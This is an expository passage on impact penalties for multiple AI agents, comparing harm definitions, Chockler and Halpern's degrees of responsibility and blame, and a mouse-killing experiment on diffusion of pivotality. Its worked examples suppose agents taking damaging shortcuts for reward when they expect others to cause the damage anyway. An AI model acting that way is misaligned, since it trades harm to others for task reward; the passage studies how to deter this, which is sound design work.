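The 16 per cent are patients who die under treatment 1 but would have survived under treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 46 per cent isn't in the paper but follows from the same assumptions, because half the patients die untreated and at least one treatment would have saved 92 per cent of those. Beckers and colleagues object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so does better than one who gives treatment 2. This is right if the doctor only minimises harm. Richens and colleagues' agent also counts survival, so it prefers treatment 2 to no treatment as long as $0.8 - 0.1\lambda > 0.5$, which holds when $\lambda$ is below 3.

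Richens and colleagues address the problem of the second culprit by letting the user block indirect effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and also indirectly by making Eve's theft unnecessary. Blocking the indirect path means assuming that Eve would have stolen nothing even if Alice hadn't taken the clubs. Bob would then have kept them, so Alice counts as harming him. Richens and colleagues let the user decide when to block a path, which Beckers and colleagues consider too much freedom.

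In reply, Richens and colleagues argue that tests for actual causation count too many things as causes. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, that sharpshooter would have held fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier instead. Because the second sharpshooter didn't in fact shoot, the test allows us to assume he still wouldn't have shot during a rescue, in which case the rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

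However, neither side's remedy works when two agents take the shortcut at the same moment. A's choice doesn't affect B's, so there is no indirect path to block. If we hold B's action fixed, B still takes the shortcut, and the damage happens with or without A. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two agents together caused the damage, and each is only part of the cause. That may be sensible as philosophy, but it doesn't determine how much a trainer should deduct from A.

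### Graded responsibility

To get a number for each agent, one has to imagine changing what the other agent did. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this agent. An agent that isn't a cause at all has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter's vote was decisive, so $N = 0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote was 11–0, five others would have had to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

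In the shortcut example, if either agent hadn't taken the shortcut, the damage would have depended on the other. Only one change is needed, so each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. If the penalty is an agent's responsibility times the damage, each loses 5. The table shows what A ends up with under three penalties.

| Penalty on A | A alone takes the shortcut | Both take it | A stops, B doesn't |
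|---|---|---|---|
| A's own impact | −7 | 3 | 0 |
| The whole damage | −7 | −7 | −10 |
| Responsibility × damage | −7 | −2 | 0 |

Only the penalty based on responsibility gives A a reason to stop when B is also taking the shortcut. Under that penalty, the only equilibrium is for no agent to take it. Chockler and Halpern propose a definition of responsibility but no training method, so this conclusion comes from calculating what agents would gain, not from training them.

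Under Shapley credit, each agent's penalty for the damage would also be 5. In general, Shapley credit differs from credit based on degrees of responsibility, because degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In the three-agent job, three workers each have a responsibility of 1/2, so each would get 6 instead of the Shapley credit of 4.

The penalty deters each agent less when more agents take the shortcut. If four agents take it, each has a responsibility of 1/4 and receives a penalty of 2.5, which is less than the reward of 3. If that reward measures a real benefit, the shortcut is worth taking, because the four agents produce a total benefit of 12 and cause damage of 10. But designers use impact penalties mainly because they don't trust the task reward to measure real benefit.

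An agent often won't know what the others are going to do. For this case Chockler and Halpern define blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed (or should have believed) before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle, nobody knows which, has a live bullet, then one marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. In the shortcut example, if A expects B to take the shortcut with probability $q$, A's blame is

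$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac12 = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

This never falls below a half, no matter how sure A is that B will do the damage anyway. A's expected impact, as a fraction of the damage, is $1 - q$, which falls to zero as $q$ approaches 1.

### How people behave when they aren't pivotal

People face the same temptation, and an experiment has tested how they respond. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered subjects 10 euros if they agreed to have a healthy young mouse killed. Those who refused got nothing, and the mouse lived. The subjects learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died.

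In the baseline condition, 124 people each decided about one mouse. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone in a group chose at the same time whether to take the 10 euros, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died.

People in groups took the money more often than people deciding alone (58.6 per cent compared with 46.0 per cent, $p = 0.04$), and the mice died in every group, even though a refusal that made the difference in a group would have saved eight mice instead of one.

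That last result is less damning evidence about morals than it sounds, because most of it comes from the rule. If people in groups had behaved like those deciding alone, the chance that all eight refused would have been $0.54^8$, or 0.7 per cent. The change in behaviour is the rise of about 13 percentage points.

Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. The moral harm of the killing is $c$ times the value of 10 euros, and $p$ is a person's estimate of the chance that all the others refuse. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if $cp \le 1$. An agent with an impact penalty similarly takes a shortcut worth 3 if the expected penalty, $10p$, is below 3.

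Subjects who thought their own choice was more likely to matter took the money less often (a rank correlation of −0.54), which fits the model. They stated these beliefs just after choosing, so some may have stated them to excuse their choices. But in a second experiment, uninvolved observers predicted others' choices much as the participants did, which suggests that the beliefs weren't only excuses. About half of people overestimated the chance that all the others would refuse, putting it at 10 per cent or more when the actual refusal rate implied about 0.2 per cent.

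Of the subjects who were certain that their choice wouldn't matter, 17.9 per cent still refused the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of all subjects followed a rule against killing regardless of the consequences. An agent trained with a penalty on its own impact has no such rule unless it learns one from another part of its training.

In the second experiment, instead of deciding about mice, people chose between 10 euros for themselves and a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Again, they chose the money more often in groups than alone. When they repeated the experiment, those in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone didn't change on average. In another version, group members chose one after the other and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had taken the money, almost everyone who chose later took it too.
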